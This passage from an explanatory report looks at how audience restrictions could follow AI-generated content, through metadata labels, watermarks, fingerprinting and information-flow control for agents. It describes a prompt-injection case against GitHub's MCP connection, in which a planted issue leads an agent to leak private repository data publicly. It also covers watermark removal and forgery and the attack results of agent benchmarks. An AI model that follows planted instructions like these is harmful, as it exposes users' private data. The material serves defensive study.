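According to O'Reilly's *Web Security, Privacy & Commerce*, critics also argued that PICS could help governments censor the internet, because a filter could block election information as easily as pornography. Archer recalls that free-speech advocates later became more positive about labelling because it was open and left the choice to parents. But Resnick and Miller noted that software elsewhere in the network could also do the filtering, so a government or internet provider could use the same labels without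 giving parents a choice. An audience label on AI outputs would carry the same risk.

W3C replaced PICS with a newer labelling format in 2009, but the format had never been the main problem. In a later essay, *Why simple content labelling is guaranteed to fail*, Archer predicts that any child-protection system relying only on voluntary labels will fail in the same way. Filters now mostly use lists of sites and analyse the content directly. This works for graphic pictures but not for the patient's passage, which would still need a label.

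### The "Restricted to Adults" tag

The American adult industry tried a much simpler label, the Restricted to Adults (RTA) tag, which dates from 2006 according to Open Rights Group's *Web content labelling*. The tag is one line of code, identical on every page, that gives the intended audience without scores or categories. Archer called it technically naive but "rather successful" within the industry and among filter makers.

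Adult websites had a reason to use the tag, since it helped them show that they were trying to keep children out. It was also useful before every site adopted it, because a filter that already analysed pages could treat the tag as strong evidence when it was present and rely on its own analysis when it wasn't. This is probably the most realistic model for an adults-only label on AI-generated pictures.

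The tag has only one setting, though, so it can't distinguish a 13-year-old from a 17-year-old, or a patient's nurse from any other adult. It is also part of the web page's code, so someone who downloads a picture from the page doesn't get the tag with it.

Software may also interpret the tag more narrowly than its name suggests. Google's SafeSearch, which removes explicit search results, filters out every page with an adult rating tag, whatever the page contains. Google's *What to do if your site is incorrectly flagged as explicit* advises owners to remove the tag from pages that are not sexually explicit. If the hospital put the tag on a public page of wound pictures, an adult nurse with SafeSearch on would not find the page either. Even the most successful audience label on the web would therefore currently cause the wrong restriction for graphic medical images.

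### What happens to credentials when people upload files

Content Credentials have no standard audience label, so there are no comparable tests of one. But journalists have tested whether platforms preserve and use the record that a file is AI-generated, and an audience label would travel with the file in the same way.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) tested one video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The reporters confirmed that the file had Content Credentials naming OpenAI as the issuer, then posted it to eight major platforms with the default settings. None kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube labeled the video, with the line "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to open.

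One video can't show how often a platform labels AI content, but it is better evidence about whether the platform strips metadata, because upload software usually treats files of the same kind in the same way. The video was also posted in the ordinary way, with no attempt to hide anything. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that just saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many platforms use.

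Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, has run larger tests of the labels that users see. For its first audit, published on October 23, 2025, it put 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or about 33%. Pinterest did best with images, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own AI tools.

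The second audit came out on March 18, 2026. Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

This is the most recent full audit, but some of its figures may be out of date. For example, TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. Indicator ran another test in August, but it covered AI companies' own detection tools instead of the platforms' labels. According to Indicator's summary, it found detectors for six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

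The audits measured something different from the Post's main result. The 67% is not a survival rate for metadata, because a missing notice could mean that the generator never wrote the metadata, that something removed it before the upload, that the platform didn't read it, or that the platform read it but showed no notice.

### Mismatched fields

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata, explained part of the March result. Google and OpenAI stated that their files were AI-generated in a Content Credentials manifest. Meta used the same vocabulary but put it in an ordinary IPTC metadata field. The platforms did not all look in both places. IPTC describes what three of them recognised:

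| Platform | Files from OpenAI | Files from Google | Files from Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pinterest | Yes | No | Yes |
| Instagram | Apparently not, since it didn't seem to read C2PA data | Apparently not, for the same reason | Some |

Pinterest read both kinds of metadata but could not interpret Google's, because Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA specification and Google's statements were more complex.

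These failures look systematic. If Indicator posted about as much material from each of the three companies, a platform that recognised everything from two of them and nothing from the third would score 67%. LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored exactly that, though they missed different material. If audience labels failed in the same way, a platform would always restrict graphic pictures from one generator but never equally graphic pictures from another.

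IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both places. That would be an easy improvement, and Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms could adopt C2PA "tomorrow" if they made it a priority. Companies would find it harder to agree on audience labels. Those in the audit failed to read one another's files even though they shared a vocabulary for "made by AI". They have none for "graphic injury, adults only", and countries disagree about which pictures need that label and at what age the restriction should end.

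### If a platform reads the label before discarding it

Defenders of Content Credentials have a good reply to the upload tests: many platforms read the data, but "it is sometimes used for internal purposes and not displayed to users", as Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator. A platform can copy the data into its own records before stripping it from the file.

An age label in a picture's metadata could be enough within one platform. The platform would read "adults only" when someone uploaded the picture, store that rule with the post, and check each viewer's account before showing the picture. The copy on the viewer's phone would not need a label. This would work better than relying on the phone's software to act on a label in the file, because the platform has some evidence of the viewer's age and controls what appears on the screen.

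The Post's finding that all eight platforms removed the credentials doesn't show that an age label would fail on any of them. Testing that would require uploading labelled pictures and trying to open them from adult and teen accounts. Checking for a visible notice would measure the wrong thing, because printing "adults only" beneath a graphic picture doesn't stop a 15-year-old from seeing the picture.

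The way platforms use AI labels gives little reason to expect them to enforce age labels without pressure. According to a summary by AI Directory, The Verge asked Meta, Google, TikTok and Spotify whether they planned to let people filter out content labelled as AI-generated, and none gave a substantive answer it could quote. Pinterest and DeviantArt have settings to reduce such content, but The Verge's writer still saw many posts that looked AI-made.

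Meta went further on December 2, 2026, announcing that Facebook and Instagram would limit the reach of realistic AI content that users had not labelled, and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly posted it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, points out that the announcement does not guarantee enforcement. But the policy does attach consequences to labelling. Meta could apply an age restriction in a similar way, and it would not have to treat every unlabelled picture as suspicious if its own software could detect the graphic ones.

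The defenders' reply fails once a file leaves the first platform. Suppose that platform reads the adults-only label, hides the picture from teenagers and shows it to an adult, who saves it and sends it to a 15-year-old through another service. The first platform applied the restriction correctly but discarded the label, so the saved copy doesn't have one and later services can't apply the restriction.

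To fix this, the first platform would have to put the label back into every copy it sent out. It could sign a new manifest for its compressed version of the picture, with a reference to the original manifest. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists having platforms and editing tools preserve credentials as a possible remedy for stripping. Platforms have a good reason to remove some metadata, such as the location a photograph's file can contain, but they could delete the location and keep the age label.

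A screenshot doesn't carry the original manifest, even if every platform has preserved it, because a screenshot is a new file made from what is on the screen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats Content Credentials as useful evidence when they are present and recommends combining them with watermarks, logs and contracts.

A copy of the lost manifest might still exist, because C2PA's specification allows a company to store manifests in a searchable repository. A service that received an unlabelled picture could compute a fingerprint, a code based on the picture's visible features, and look for a match. Unlike the hash, a fingerprint can match a near-duplicate, such as a compressed copy. But different pictures can also share a fingerprint, so the service might restrict the wrong one. It would also have to run a search for every picture it received, and would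 find nothing if the generator had never stored a manifest. Another option is to hide a pointer to the stored manifest in the picture itself, where a screenshot might preserve it.

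## Can a watermark carry the restriction?

A watermark is a signal hidden in a picture, recording or text that a detector can find but people don't notice. Because the signal is part of the content itself, it can remain in a copy that has lost its metadata. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives screenshots as an example of a change that a watermark may survive when metadata does not. A hidden "adults only" mark could therefore still be in a picture when it reaches a 15-year-old's phone, even if the file's label was stripped on the way.

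AI companies now use watermarks to help people find out whose AI system made something. A watermark that carried an audience label would have to hold more information, and the receiving software would have to look for it.

### How a picture gets its mark

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the system with which Google DeepMind had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. It works in four steps:

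1. The image generator finishes a picture, *x*.
2. A neural network called the encoder makes small changes across the picture and produces a marked version, *f(x)*. The visible difference between the two must stay below a set limit.
3. Later, a second network, the decoder, examines a picture and gives it a score.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the detector reports a mark.

The developers train the two networks together. During training they resize, compress and filter the pictures, so that the decoder learns to find the mark after ordinary changes and to ignore pictures that never had one. They then set the threshold to give a chosen rate of false alarms.

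A stronger mark is easier to detect and can hold more information, but people are more likely to see it. Gowal and colleagues found this trade-off particularly difficult for logos, sparse drawings and black-and-white images, so a line drawing of a wound could be harder to mark than a realistic photograph of one.

SynthID adds its mark after the generator has finished, so it works with any generator. This would suit an audience label, because the hospital's assistant could mark the wound-care guide's pictures after the image generator returned them, even if the generator had no information about who would see them.

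### From "made by this system" to "adults only"

The simplest watermark has no message. A detector either finds it or doesn't, and a positive result means only that a particular system probably made or processed the picture. Other watermarks have a payload, which is a string of bits. An encoder embeds the bits in the picture, and a decoder tries to read them back.

A payload of *b* bits can distinguish 2ᵇ messages. Two bits are enough for four age brackets, such as "everyone", "13 and over", "16 and over" and "18 and over". Twenty bits can distinguish 1,048,576 recipients or documents. The care-team rule could use a 20-bit payload as a reference number for the hospital's current list of carers.

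These figures leave out error correction. Suppose that, after someone compresses a picture, the decoder reads each bit correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would read a 2-bit age label correctly about 90% of the time (0.95²), but a 20-bit number only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If the encoder stored every bit three times and the decoder took a majority vote, the success rates would rise to about 99% and 86%, but the number would take up 60 bits instead of 20. More efficient error-correcting codes add fewer bits, but all of them add some.

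False alarms are a problem even for a detector that seems very accurate. Gowal and colleagues compare watermarks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On a platform with 10 million unmarked images, a detector with that rate would wrongly flag 10,000. If the platform also had 10,000 marked images and the detector found 90% of them, more than half of the flagged images would be unmarked.

If each of the 10,000 false alarms came with a random 2-bit age label, about 2,500 ordinary pictures would be labelled adults-only. With ten check bits added, a random reading would pass the check about once in 1,024 times, so only about ten of the false alarms would get through. A 2-bit label can therefore work at scale, provided that the watermark has room for considerably more than two bits.

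### How text gets its mark

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, often picking at random from several acceptable candidates. A text watermark makes that pick using numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding few words, instead of ordinary random numbers. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Readers won't notice that the key determined the choice, but someone who has the key can check whether the words in a passage match it more often than they would by chance.

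Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's text watermarking method. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) explain in *Watermarks Without Verification* that this method runs a small tournament at each step. The model draws several candidate tokens, the key determines each one's score, and the candidates with higher scores advance.

A simplified version shows why detection depends on the kind of text. Suppose the model draws two candidates and the key scores each distinct token 0 or 1, with equal chances. If the draws are different tokens, the winner scores 1 three times in four. If they are the same token, the key has nothing to decide, and the score is 1 half the time. When the two draws differ in a share *D* of the steps, the average score is

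1/2 + D/4

Over *n* tokens, unmarked text averages 1/2, with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). Marked text averages three standard deviations above that when n = 36/D². That takes 144 tokens for prose in which the draws differ half the time (D = 1/2) and 3,600 for code in which they differ a tenth of the time (D = 1/10). The real method uses more rounds and gets more signal from each token, but it still gets less from predictable text.

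SynthID-Text as published has no payload. Other methods add one by using a different key for each message, so a company could watermark "adults only" text with one key and "everyone" text with another. The detector would try both keys and report which one matched.

None of this would protect the patient's passage in the wound-care guide. The assistant copied it from the record, so the watermark had no word choices to influence. If the assistant had rewritten the passage, the result might have been 40 words long, which is too short for the watermark to be detected reliably.

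### What companies mark, and why

OpenAI began adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API in May 2026, alongside Content Credentials. It extended SynthID to audio on July 31. Anyone can upload a file to OpenAI's public verification tool, which checks images, audio files and PDFs for these signals. Developers can build the same check into their own products.

OpenAI developed its own text watermark, textGrain, instead of using SynthID. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on October 5, presents textGrain as a response to the EU's AI Act. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU would start getting watermarked text over the following weeks, and that API customers anywhere could opt in. OpenAI gives the detector only to researchers and expert organisations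 that it approves. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that ordinary users therefore can't check a passage themselves.

Anthropic marks text from its supported models worldwide. Its detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media and independent researchers, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

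These systems identify which tool a file came from. OpenAI's help page says that a positive result doesn't identify who made the file or why. The nurse's link page could send every picture to OpenAI's checking service, which would identify the wound photographs as coming from an OpenAI tool. A birthday card made with an OpenAI tool would get the same result, so the page would have to restrict both or neither.

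The laws behind this work also concern origin. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026. It requires that AI outputs be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", as quoted by CREATe, a copyright research centre. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*. About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, and the European Commission published separate guidelines on July 20, as DLA Piper (2026) reports.

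California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. As amended in 2025, it applies to companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in each file. Where feasible, the disclosure must include the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The disclosure requirement doesn't cover text. From January 2027, large online platforms must also not knowingly strip provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard.

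A company could obey both laws and still show the wound pictures to a child. The Californian identifier might still be useful as a reference number for an audience rule. A platform would read the identifier and ask the image's maker whether the picture was for adults, but the Act doesn't require the maker to keep such a rule or the platform to ask.

### How often detectors find the mark

Text detectors vary widely even on unedited passages. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two openly available models. OpenAI published results for textGrain. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral on December 2, 2026, reports tests of the company's new watermark.

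| Watermark | Passage | False-alarm target | Share detected | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, open-source version | Prose, 200 tokens | 1% | 39% | Nemecek and colleagues |
| SynthID-Text, open-source version | Prose, 400 tokens | 1% | 56–59% | Nemecek and colleagues |
| textGrain | Psychology, 200 tokens | 1% | About 80% | Rijo |
| textGrain | Psychology, 400 tokens | 1% | About 95% | Rijo |
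| Keyrings | Mistral's test outputs, 256 tokens | 0.1% | 91–95% | Mistral |

The rows come from different models and texts, so they aren't a fair ranking of the methods. Mistral compared several methods on the same model and found that its own did better than SynthID-Text and textGrain. OpenAI had reported that its method, textGrain, matched or exceeded the others it tested, including SynthID-Text. Nemecek and colleagues note that the field has no agreed test to settle such disputes.

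Two hundred tokens is roughly 150 words, so even the better results apply to passages longer than many chat replies. On code, the open-source SynthID-Text detector did little better than chance. The researchers could not test the version in Claude, whose settings Anthropic has not disclosed.

Editing weakens the signal quickly. Rijo reported that detection of textGrain fell to 17% after changes to 25% of the words. The key's choice at each step depends partly on nearby words, so an edit also affects the signal from unchanged words near it. If the choice depends on the previous four tokens, randomly changing a quarter of the tokens leaves only about 24% (0.75⁵) with both the token and its context intact. In the simplified model above, a detector would then need a passage about 18 times as long for the same confidence. OpenAI's method differs in its details, but this dependence on nearby words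 probably accounts for much of the drop.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) reach a related theoretical result in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. They calculate how much marked text must survive editing for any detector to find it, as documents grow longer. When the model had little choice of words, textGrain needs a larger share to survive than Gumbel-max, the kind of watermark on which Mistral built Keyrings. In one case under their formulas, ignoring constants, a 10,000-token document would need about 40% of its marked tokens to survive with textGrain and about 6% with Gumbel-max. These limits are for very long texts and don't predict the result for a particular page, but they suggest that a better detector alone can't fix textGrain's weakness after heavy editing.

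A full paraphrase damages a watermark even more. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) paraphrased texts in which a detector had first found a watermark. The watermark was lost in every text marked with either of two older methods, and in 58 of 59 marked with a toolkit version of SynthID-Text. The toolkit version had detected only 20% of its texts before paraphrasing, so its overall detection rate afterwards was about 0.3%. An earlier test that the paper cites found higher detection rates for SynthID-Text, about 50% after paraphrasing and 23% after translation. The difference shows how much detection depends on the settings and the length of the passage, but none of these rates would be good enough for a rule about patient records.

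Image watermarks survive ordinary handling much better, since their designers train them on it, but they are more vulnerable to deliberate removal. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) cut decoders' accuracy in reading payload bits by between 25% and 48% across 96 combinations of images and watermarks. If accuracy started near 100%, it ended between 52% and 75%, and guessing would give 50%. At 75%, without error correction, a 2-bit age label would be read correctly 56% of the time, and a 20-bit number about 0.3% of the time.

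Most leaks in the earlier cases of shared links were accidents, and people who leak something by accident wouldn't be trying to remove a watermark. But an adults-only mark would give some people a reason to remove it. After Anthropic announced its text watermark, a tool that claimed to remove it collected more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

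Someone could also forge a mark, putting "everyone" on a graphic picture or "adults only" on a news photograph that they wanted fewer people to see. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev forged and removed text watermarks with average success rates above 80%. They attacked methods older than textGrain and Keyrings, so the rate may not apply to current products.

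Gowal and colleagues list forgery and removal among the threats to SynthID-Image, and suggest limiting how often outsiders can query the detector. That limit conflicts with the use of an audience label, because every platform that might show a picture has to read the label, and each new reader gives attackers another chance to study it. Some text watermarks avoid part of the problem by letting anyone check a mark with a public key that can't create one. The AI companies' current detectors don't offer a comparable check for audience rules, because their marks don't contain any.

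### A different copy for each reader

The hospital could instead use recipient fingerprinting, which hides a different number in each care team member's copy of the guide. If a copy turned up on a public website, the hospital would read the number and look up who had received that copy. The number needs only 4 bits for a team of 12 and 20 bits for a company with a million customers.

Such short numbers fail when recipients compare their copies. Suppose one nurse's copy contains 0011 and another's contains 0101. The copies differ in the second and third positions, so the nurses could mix them to produce 0001 or 0111, either of which might belong to an innocent colleague.

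Boneh and Shaw studied this problem in *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data* (1998), assuming that people can alter only the positions where their copies differ. They proved that if there are three or more recipients and two of them may work together, no code can identify a guilty one with certainty. But a code can make the chance of error as small as the distributor likes.

Their basic construction is easiest to follow with three recipients, Ana, Ben and Cleo. The distributor secretly shuffles two blocks of marked positions through the document:

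| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | All 1s | All 1s |
| Ben | All 0s | All 1s |
| Cleo | All 0s | All 0s |

If Ben and Cleo make a mixed copy, they see no difference in block 1 and leave it full of 0s, so any 1 there implicates Ana. Likewise, any 0 in block 2 implicates Cleo. If Ana and Cleo work together, they see a difference at every position but can't tell which block a position belongs to. Whatever they do, the two blocks should end up with about the same share of 1s. A large difference between the blocks implicates Ben, the only person whose own copy differs between them. Longer blocks make a misleading difference less likely.

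The drawback of Boneh and Shaw's code is its length, which for large groups grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of people who might collude. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced this to the square. The distributor picks a secret probability *p* for each position and gives each recipient a 1 there with that probability. When a leaked copy has a 1 in that position, every recipient with a 1 gains √((1−p)/p) points and everyone else loses √(p/(1−p)).

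If *p* is 0.1, sharing the rare 1 earns 3 points and lacking it costs a third of a point. An innocent person's expected score is zero, because 0.1 × 3 = 0.9 × 1/3. The colluders had to build the leaked copy from their own bits, so at least one of them should end up with a high score. The original code needs about

100 × c² × ln(n/ε)

bits for *n* recipients, up to *c* colluders and a probability *ε* of accusing anyone innocent. For a million recipients, two colluders and a 0.1% chance of a false accusation, that is about 8,400 bits after rounding up the logarithm. For ten colluders it is 210,000. Later researchers cut the constant considerably, but Tardos also proved that no code can improve on this rate of growth by more than a constant factor.

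Invisible image watermarks that survive ordinary handling usually hold tens or hundreds of bits. A long video could hold thousands across its frames, but a single picture of a wound could not. For still pictures and short texts, fingerprinting is therefore realistic mainly against a careless or dishonest recipient acting alone.

Fingerprinting also acts too late to enforce the rules in this example. By the time the hospital reads the number in a leaked copy, the 15-year-old has already seen the pictures or a stranger has read the patient's history. The number identifies the copy that leaked, but the nurse who received that copy may simply have lost a phone. Fingerprints can still deter people who know about them and help an organisation find a weak point. They can't do either for an open link, because every visitor gets the same copy.

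Fingerprinting also reduces privacy, because the distributor must keep a record of who received what. A nurse who sent a regulator evidence of dangerous care could be identified from the document alone. So could a reader who forwarded a chatbot's answer about an illness, if the company had marked each customer's answers differently. A two-bit age label doesn't create this problem, since millions of pictures would share it.

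Text watermarks can identify customers without any visible payload. A company could give each customer a separate key and later check which one matched a passage. Anthropic says its watermark carries no identifying information, and Nemecek and colleagues offer no evidence that it does. But they point out that outsiders can't tell from the text whether a company uses one shared key or a separate key for each customer. They recommend independent audits of how companies assign keys, which seems a reasonable condition for any system that marks private conversations.

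### When another model makes a new version

Suppose the nurse's guide does carry a watermark, and an outside agent summarises it in 60 words. The watermark is a pattern in the first model's word choices. A different model chooses the words of the summary, using its own key or none, so the patient's details can come through intact while the summary may have no trace of the first pattern.

The summary may also get a new watermark. Anthropic says a translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark even when somebody else wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word. A detector would then correctly show that Claude had processed the text, but not that the hospital's assistant was the earlier source or that only the care team may read the passage.

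Pictures can lose their marks in the same way. If an agent describes the wound in words and sends the description to another image generator, the generator never receives the marked pixels. It may produce an equally graphic picture with a new mark from its own maker. If the agent sends the picture itself, the mark might survive an edit to one corner, but a complete redrawing would replace the pixels that contained it. SynthID-Image was trained to survive cropping, compression and similar changes to an existing picture, which is much easier than surviving a complete redrawing.

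The second product could fix this for pictures by reading the payload before it starts and writing the same payload into its output. It would need access to the first company's decoder and an agreement on what the bits mean. A 60-word summary is too short to hold a reliable payload, so the agent's software would have to store the rule separately from the text and attach it to whatever the model wrote.

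## Can a list of permitted readers follow data through an agent's tools?

The software that runs an agent can store a restriction separately from the text or picture it covers. It records who may read each document the agent opens, applies the same limits to whatever the agent writes afterwards, and checks the recipients against those limits before sending anything. Computer scientists have studied this method, called information-flow control, since the 1970s. It doesn't depend on the model keeping track of the restriction, and the restriction still applies if the agent paraphrases the document.

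### Label, propagate, check

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a 2026 article about the company's prototypes, describes three steps:

1. **Label.** Each piece of data gets labels when the agent reads it. A confidentiality label can be a level, such as "public", or a reader set, which lists the people allowed to read the data. An integrity label marks the source as trusted or untrusted.
2. **Propagate.** Anything the agent produces takes on the restrictions of all the data that went into it.
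3. **Check.** Before each tool call, a program separate from the model compares the labels with a policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

With reader sets, the second step is an intersection. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of one document that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. Only B and C may read a text derived from both:

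{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The text might reveal something from the second document to A, or something from the first to D. The agent may send the text only if every recipient is in the resulting set.

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also written to Alex. After reading both emails, the agent drafts a reply to Marco. The reply's reader set is

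{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't in the set, so the agent can't send the reply without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on the first email, the result would be

{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

The agent could then send the reply. It still couldn't copy in Priya, because the reply might contain something from Marco's email, which Priya never received.

The calculation depends on what the agent has read, not on what it writes. In the first case, the software would stop even a reply that read only "I'll get back to you on Monday". Software can't reliably determine which documents in a model's context influenced a sentence, so it treats every document as an influence.

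### The GitHub private-repository leak

Much recent work on agents addresses prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material a model will read and the model follows them. Researchers demonstrated such an attack on the connection between AI agents and GitHub, where programmers store code in public or private repositories. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which AI applications access external tools and data sources.

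*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) reconstructs the attack. A user asks an agent to deal with the open issues (bug reports and requests) in a public repository. An attacker has posted an issue there asking for a chapter about the project's author, based on all of the author's repositories. The agent lists the repositories, opens a private one and copies personal information from it into a public file. The user's account has permission for every step, so checking the requester would reveal nothing wrong.

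Under Microsoft's scheme, the issue is labeled "public" and "untrusted", and the private repository is labeled "private" and "trusted". Once the agent has read both, its context is private and untrusted, and the policy stops it from posting anything publicly. The attack therefore fails at the last step, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. An agent that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, can continue without interruption.

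Ntousakis's system labels tools instead of data. It would stop the attack earlier, when an agent that had read a public issue tried to open a private repository. Labelling a few tools is less work than labelling every file, but one tool may read both public and private files. Its developer would then have to split it in two or make it report which kind of file it opened.

These labels are levels, so they are less precise than reader sets. Two private repositories can have different members. A policy that only restricts copying to public destinations would let an agent copy material from one private repository to the other, even if some members of the second had no right to see it.

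### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) and FIDES (Costa et al., 2025) both use two language models, or two separate sessions of one model. One plans and can call tools, while the other reads untrusted material but has no tools, so an instruction hidden in that material can't make it send an email.

In CaMeL, the planning model writes a complete Python program from the user's request before it sees any data. For "send Julie a summary of the meeting notes", the program would fetch the notes, get a summary from the second model, and send it to Julie. An instruction hidden in the notes could spoil the summary but couldn't add another recipient.

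*SPA* (2026) explains that CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may receive it. CaMeL's policies are Python functions that allow or deny a tool call, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026).

FIDES plans one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the planner's current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have the second model extract information from it. The planner can also open the variable, but its context then takes on the stricter label, which may rule out later actions.

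| | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Who plans | A model that writes the whole program in advance | A model that chooses each step as it goes |
| What the software tracks | Each value's origin and permitted recipients | Integrity and confidentiality labels on messages, variables and tool calls |
| Main guarantee | Untrusted data can't add steps to the program | Restricted data can't flow directly to a forbidden destination |
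| What can still happen | Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs | Someone who sees which tools the agent calls may infer something about the data |

These guarantees require correct labels, suitable policies and trustworthy tools. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also identifies ways for a secret to escape CaMeL's tracking and notes that CaMeL has no formal proof comparable to FIDES's.

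Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Its attacks hide instructions in the data that agents read. The table gives results with GPT-4o. Completion rates are for runs without attacks, and the last column excludes attacks that the benchmark wrongly counted as successful.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
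|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The checks were enough to stop the attacks, and without them FIDES let 21 through. Hiding data in variables mainly helped the agent finish more tasks despite the checks. It raised the share of tasks completed by about 8 percentage points on average with GPT-4o and 16 with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

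*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. However, Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that it completed only 67% of tasks under its strict policy. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. Across five models, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. All the remaining successful attacks came from text that one agent passed to another, so protecting each agent separately doesn't fully protect the group. On another benchmark, CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest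 models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in that test without CaMeL. AgentDojo's attacks are now too easy to show much about the best models, which is partly why *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) left the benchmark out of its evaluation. But in a large test cited by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attackers who adapted their methods still had some success against every leading model.

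A bigger limitation for audience rules is that these attack tests measure only hijacking. Costa and colleagues counted how often planted instructions succeeded, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no policy on who may receive data. Neither result shows how often a reader set would stop an agent from sending a document to the wrong person when there is no attack.

### Microsoft's prototypes

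Microsoft puts labels in a metadata field that MCP already provides. A label can cover a whole tool call or just one part of it. For example, a call that posts to a channel in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service, could have one label for the call and a separate set of permitted readers for the message.

The article includes a sample policy for such a post:

1. If the agent's context is trusted, allow the message.
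2. Otherwise, fetch the channel's current member list and remove everyone in the message's reader set. If nobody is left, allow the message.
3. If anyone is left, ask the user, and list the people who would newly be able to read it.

For a message with the reader set {Alex, Priya} and a channel that also includes Marco, the second step gives

{Alex, Priya, Marco} − {Alex, Priya} = {Marco}

and the software asks before posting. The code has a "deny" option too, but unauthorised readers lead to "ask" first, so a person decides.

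Fetching the list at the time of posting lets the check use the actual recipients, which most of the methods in earlier sections didn't have. Like the age rule in ChatGPT's group chats, the check doesn't cover people who join later and can read the history.

The first step is a weakness for audience rules because it allows a message from a trusted context regardless of who is in the channel. Costa and colleagues reason that no attacker could have caused the wider sharing, so it "can be assumed to be intentional". But they warn that models can misread a request even when all the data is trusted.

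Suppose the same policy covered Alex's email, and the software treated messages from inside the company as trusted. The reply to Marco would still have the reader set {Alex}, but the policy would allow it without checking that set. It would block an outsider's attempt to get the sales figures but not the agent's own mistake. The simplest fix is to compare the recipients with the reader set in every context. Users would then get more questions, including when they wanted to share something more widely.

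Microsoft has built the method into two products as experiments. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a text terminal, keeps one label for its whole context and updates it after every tool result. It has policies for only some of GitHub's tools and doesn't yet support other MCP servers. The Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, can block a call or ask for approval. Developers can also do a dry run to see what the checks would block before turning them on. According to Microsoft's documentation, the framework's confidentiality labels have three fixed levels (public, private and user identity), so they can't specify one patient's care team.

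### Reader sets that shrink too far

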